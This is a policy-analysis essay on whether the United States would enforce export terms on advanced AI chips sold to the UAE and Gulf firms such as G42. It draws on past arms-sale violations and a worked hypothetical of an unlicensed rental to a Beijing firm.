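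The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require that advanced chips have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a computer at a known location. A reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. This can show that a chip is somewhere near Abu Dhabi without revealing what it is doing. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that customers could install to show the location of their chips. Because installation is voluntary, the software is unlikely to catch a buyer who intends to break the rules.

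Location checks would help with smuggled chips but not with remote access, since a chip rented to a Chinese company stays where it is. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. That would be a firmer legal basis than the November rule, under which BIS has to regulate access indirectly through the movement and use of the chips.

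### Action against partner governments

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS had penalized the Emirati or Saudi government, G42 or Humain over AI chips. This is weak evidence about how BIS would respond to a violation, because the two companies received their first large authorizations only in November 2025, and BIS may have settled smaller problems privately.

BIS has put many Emirati trading firms on the Entity List, frequently for supplying Iran or Russia. These firms mattered little to the Emirati government or to American chipmakers.

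G42 came under pressure before it had much access to chips. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List because of its Chinese ties. G42 had already said it would remove Chinese equipment, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a deal that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 changed its business to gain access to American technology, though BIS had imposed no penalty.

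Washington has also threatened the export status of the UAE as a whole. In 2007 BIS proposed a new group for countries with a high risk of diversion, and officials and traders widely understood the UAE to be the main target because goods were passing through Dubai to Iran. The UAE adopted an export control law that August, and BIS never placed any country in the group. In the July 2026 rule, BIS cited the UAE's export control system as one reason for allowing it to receive chips without a license.

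## Judging whether a chip deal's terms would be enforced

Nobody has publicly shown that a Gulf buyer broke the terms on its AI chips, so the arms cases are the best evidence of what Washington would do if one did. The inference from arms to chips has four premises:

1. The same government would decide, and its officials would again weigh the partner's alliance and money against the breach.
2. Investigators would again depend on the partner to establish the facts.
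3. In arms sales, these conditions led to penalties that were usually temporary, and apparently never to the formal one.
4. Chips do not differ from weapons in a way that would change the result.

Analysts already compare chips with arms, but mostly when arguing about who should approve a sale. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted "arms-sale style" oversight after President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Their bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would apply the review process Congress has used for arms since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Extending the comparison to violations after delivery is an inference from the arms cases, as are the odds in the invented Emirati example.

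### What carries over from arms

The Trump administration already considered the UAE's alliance and money when it approved the chips. BIS justified the July 2026 rule partly by citing Emirati help in the war against Iran. The Commerce Department reportedly authorized the first large sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If BIS later suspected G42 of a violation, it would be investigating a company whose government had promised those investments.

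Trump's family also has a financial tie to G42's chairman, which has no clear counterpart in the arms episodes. Just Security notes that before the 2025 approvals, the chairman bought a stake worth about $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff. The stake gives Trump another reason to avoid a quarrel with G42, though this doesn't show that it influenced the approvals.

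The sums are also larger. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* describes a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to the UAE. At an assumed $30,000 each, these would cost $15 billion a year, roughly 27 times the value of the armored vehicle sale that followed the Yemen inquiry. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the withheld ones to someone else, so withholding them would cost less than withholding fighter jets, which can sit in storage for years, as Pakistan's did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who opposes the UAE rule, described an "extreme supply shortage" in the United States, according to The Edge Singapore.

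The premise about facts is only partly true. To investigate a suspicious rental, BIS needs the operator's contracts, its payment records and the identity of the customer's owners. American courts can order Microsoft to hand these over if it runs the data center. If G42 runs it, BIS has to ask for them, much as the State Department had to ask the UAE about its vehicles, unless G42 has become an American company by then.

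War could make the facts harder to establish in either case. Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. An operator that had sent chips elsewhere could report them destroyed in an attack, and inspectors might find only wreckage. Investigators in Yemen had similar trouble telling captured vehicles from ones the UAE had handed over.

### How chips differ

BIS can punish a company without accusing its government of anything, which makes a response more likely. This matters a lot for a private Emirati data center but much less for G42, because Abu Dhabi would be unlikely to treat a fine on G42 as a purely commercial matter. G42's chairman, Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser (Il Foglio, *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE*, 2026).

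The United States is also more likely to enforce a chip deal's terms because it fears that a breach would benefit China. When BIS issued the November rule on remote access, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Washington's treatment of Israel over the Harpy drones in 2005 shows how far it may go when it thinks a partner is helping China's military.

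But the US position on China is less consistent now. Trump has allowed licensed sales to Chinese customers of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. An Emirati company could fairly ask why renting them the weaker H100 deserves a severe penalty.

Enforcement is less likely because the AECA's duties to report violations to Congress do not cover chips. The State Department often neglected those duties, but GAO could audit the department against them. BIS has no equivalent duty, and license information is generally confidential, so officials could settle a breach of chip terms without Congress or the public learning of it.

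The threat of a cutoff is also weaker for chips. An F-16 fleet needs a steady supply of American parts, but a data center can keep using delivered chips for years. Congress seems unlikely to change this soon. The draft Chip Security Act avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

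A buyer that wants to train leading AI models, however, needs each new generation of chips. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the processing performance of the H100, so a company that misses a year or two of deliveries falls well behind. Pakistan, by contrast, plans to fly its F-16s through 2040. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can currently supply high-end chips at scale, and that it should use this position to impose clear conditions. New chips are therefore more like the F-35, for which Israel changed its export laws, than the cluster shells that Israel could make itself.

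That leverage depends on how much Gulf companies want the most advanced chips. Just Security reports signs that demand for them is weakening in the region as companies turn to applying existing technology. A company that mainly runs banking software could keep using its old chips for a long time.

Together, the differences make a penalty for a private operator more likely than the arms cases suggest. For G42, they roughly cancel out.

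### An Emirati operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose that in January 2027 an Emirati company with the same license-free approval as G42 starts renting 1,000 H100s to a firm headquartered in Beijing. The company has never served the firm before, and it does not apply for a license. Each H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,830, so the rental comes to about 15.8 million, about 32% over BIS's threshold of 12 million. The company has therefore broken the November rule.

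**Discovery.** A reporter, a competitor or a former employee would probably expose the rental. An inspector would probably miss it, because all 1,000 chips would still be in their racks. Annual missile inventories have the same limit, since they do not show what the partner has been firing at. Reporters were the first to trace the UAE's vehicles in Yemen and made the Megaspeed inquiry public. BIS would be more likely to discover a rental itself if operators had to report their large customers and those customers' ultimate owners.

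BIS would almost certainly open an inquiry after a detailed press report, but the inquiry might well take more than a year, as those into the UAE's vehicles and Megaspeed did. The operator could argue that it dealt with a Singapore subsidiary and had no reason to know about the Beijing parent, or that the chips ran an exempt recommender system.

If the operator had split the rental between two Chinese firms, it could also dispute the threshold. In the November rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether separate customers count together. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify this. The inquiry would go faster if BIS held back new chips until the operator produced its records. The hold on armored vehicles did not work quickly, but the UAE may not have needed more of them.

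BIS would most likely publish no finding. It might tell a few members of Congress that the operator had misunderstood the rule and corrected the problem, much as the State Department said in 2020 that the UAE had "a better understanding" of its obligations. The operator could easily correct the problem by removing 242 of the 1,000 chips, which would bring the rental just under the threshold. A formal charge would be much more likely if emails showed that the operator knew who owned its customer, or if the operator were American-owned, because BIS has been willing to charge American companies.

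Congress and the public would probably learn about the outcome from a leak, as they did with the letter to Pakistan and the hold on the UAE's vehicles. If BIS fined the operator, though, it would most likely announce the settlement. A law requiring BIS to report open inquiries would make secrecy harder.

The operator would probably end or reduce the rental, promise to screen its customers better and perhaps wait a few months for new chips. G42 made similar concessions under pressure in 2024, when it sold its Chinese stakes. BIS could also fine the operator twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a year's rental would bring in about $17.5 million, so the fine could reach about $35 million if BIS treated the year as one transaction. A fine of that size alone would not hurt a large operator. Evidence that the tenant worked for the Chinese military would make the case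 more like Israel's in 2005, and might lead BIS to end the operator's license-free access.

A public penalty based on a finding requires several things to happen within about two years of the first press report. These are rough judgments:

- BIS opens an inquiry: 90%
- The inquiry reaches a conclusion: 50%, because the vehicle inquiry ended but Megaspeed's has dragged on, and 23 of the State Department's 53 open arms cases were more than three years old
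- BIS concludes that the operator needed a license: 70%
- BIS imposes a public penalty: 50%

Multiplying these gives about 16%. A temporary delay in new chips, without any finding, is more likely. Its chance is perhaps 50%, about the share of well-known arms episodes that had material consequences. BIS could impose a delay even on an operator that normally needs no license by telling the supplier that particular shipments now require one, as it told Nvidia in April 2025 about H20 sales to China. The chance that BIS would lower the UAE's own export status is probably below 5%.

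### Terms that would make enforcement likelier

The estimated chance of a public penalty depends heavily on whether the inquiry finishes. If a deadline raised the chance of finishing from 50% to 90%, the chance of a penalty would rise from 16% to 28%. The State Department's arms investigators have no deadline.

**Approvals that expire** require officials to decide to keep supplying a partner, whereas permanent ones require them to decide to stop. The Pressler Amendment worked this way, and it blocked Pakistan's F-16s in 1990. But presidents had made the required certification while they needed Pakistan against the Soviet army. Failure to renew must also have consequences. In 2019 the State Department skipped two certifications about Saudi and Emirati conduct in Yemen, and arms sales continued because the law did not make sales conditional on them.

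G42's approval will lapse on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts. However, BIS tied that deadline to whether G42 becomes an American company, not to how it has used its chips. When Emirati companies apply for access to other sensitive items under the July rule, BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record", according to the Federal Register. That test is more relevant here, and BIS could apply it to G42's renewal.

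**Staged deliveries** work best when each stage is small compared with what the buyer still wants. In 2006 the United States refused to deliver new F-16s until Pakistan met the security plan. Pakistan accepted the American monitors, but once it had the jets it kept other assessors out for four years. The hold on vehicles for the UAE came late, after at least 815 had arrived. The November 2025 authorization for G42 was more promising because it covered only up to 35,000 chips, while G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier discussions, according to Just Security. At that rate, G42 would have needed another license after about four months. The July rule removed this check by letting G42 buy without limit.

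**Preset penalties** are useful only if they are mild enough for an administration to apply. The AECA's formal, preset penalty has gone unused partly because it is so severe. The 2007 limit on cluster munitions was more practical because officials could apply it without judging the buyer's conduct. For chips, the contract could automatically block an operator's new purchases until the operator ended an unlicensed rental and opened its records. An administration could accept that without accusing the Emirati government of bad faith. The consequences BIS threatened in November for countries that tolerate evasion are harsher, and BIS left itself free not to impose them.

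**Independent audits** help if the auditors examine how the operator uses the chips. The 1992 Patriot inspection in Israel could account for missiles but not copied manuals. New Lines Institute suggests making chip trackers part of bilateral rules and using the UAE's own export control system. Neither measure would necessarily reveal the Beijing tenant. A tracker would show the chips in Abu Dhabi, where they belonged, and the Emirati government might have reason to overlook the rental. An auditor would need to examine contracts, payments and usage records, and report directly to BIS.

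BIS's January 2026 policy for licensed sales to China requires recipients to use rigorous procedures to screen customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register. The July rule did not attach a similar condition to G42's approval, but the November rule partly makes up for this by requiring data centers to check their customers' ownership.

**Mandatory reports to Congress** have had a mixed record in arms sales, and the leading proposal to require them for chips would not cover the Gulf. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require notice only for exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) says the Senate version would also speed up trusted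 American companies' exports to allies and partners. A Gulf sale might then get less scrutiny than before.

The White House's AI czar has criticized even the narrower proposal, Lawfare reports. Extending it to the Gulf would probably not stop many sales, since Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution.

Reports about violations would be more useful than notice of sales. The State Department told Congress about only three arms violations in six years, partly because officials waited to confirm each one. BIS should have to report when it opens an inquiry and again after a fixed period, whatever it has found. In the vehicle case, congressional sources revealed the hold, so giving committees information early can create pressure even if they never vote.

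Small stages combined with audits are the most promising of these terms. They give the partner a reason to cooperate while it waits for later stages, and BIS can withhold the next stage without a formal finding. They would still depend on an administration willing to withhold it.

### Whether the Gulf safeguards are credible

The American and Emirati governments argue that closer partnership makes the chips safer. In the July rule, BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and said its officer there works closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion (Federal Register). The UAE welcomed the decision as a boost to technology cooperation and the defense partnership (Ata, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the decision would strengthen AI security and disputed what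 he considered inaccurate commentary (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The strongest part of this argument is that the UAE now has more to lose. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials told researchers they were "decoupling" from China in AI and accepted the security reasons for US export controls. It also found that the UAE was trying to keep broader economic ties with China, and that China was pressing hard to strengthen its technological influence in the region. Israel's experience after 2005 supports the American hope, since Israel wanted access to the F-35, tightened its controls and stopped selling arms to China.

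Critics doubt both the terms and Washington's ability to enforce them. According to The Edge Singapore, McGuire warned that the UAE could become a "backdoor for China". CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* said in 2025 that the agency responsible for enforcement was understaffed and underfunded. CEPA contrasted Trump's deals with Microsoft's 2024 sales to the UAE, on which the Biden administration set stringent conditions, including that G42 cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

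The most detailed criticism, published in Just Security, is that the July rule removed security conditions and limits on Chinese remote access that the United States had imposed through licenses, while the UAE appeared to make no new security commitments. The article also warns that Washington would have less visibility and less legal authority to protect *model weights*, the files that contain a trained AI system, from theft. It predicts that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will seek similar treatment. If they get it, BIS will have even fewer licenses to withhold.

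The November rule addresses part of this criticism by covering large rentals to Chinese companies. But it does not restore the other security conditions that came with G42's licenses, and BIS has to learn about a rental before it can enforce the new limit.

On enforcement, the arms record supports the critics more than their opponents. The United States' close partnership with Pakistan allowed it to place technicians on Pakistani bases, yet it kept supporting the F-16s after Pakistan blocked security assessments. The United States had sold Saudi Arabia and the UAE tens of billions of dollars in arms and services, but could not show that it had investigated possible misuse in their air war. In both cases, the partnership gave American officials more access but also more reason not to press a complaint.

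The official argument is stronger on deterrence. G42 may avoid Chinese customers because it wants next year's chips, even if it expects little punishment for a single violation. Just Security notes that the July decision could be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes, which gives G42 another reason to comply. But the same uncertainty encourages it to buy as many chips as it can now. Once it has enough for several years, the threat of a cutoff will deter it much less.
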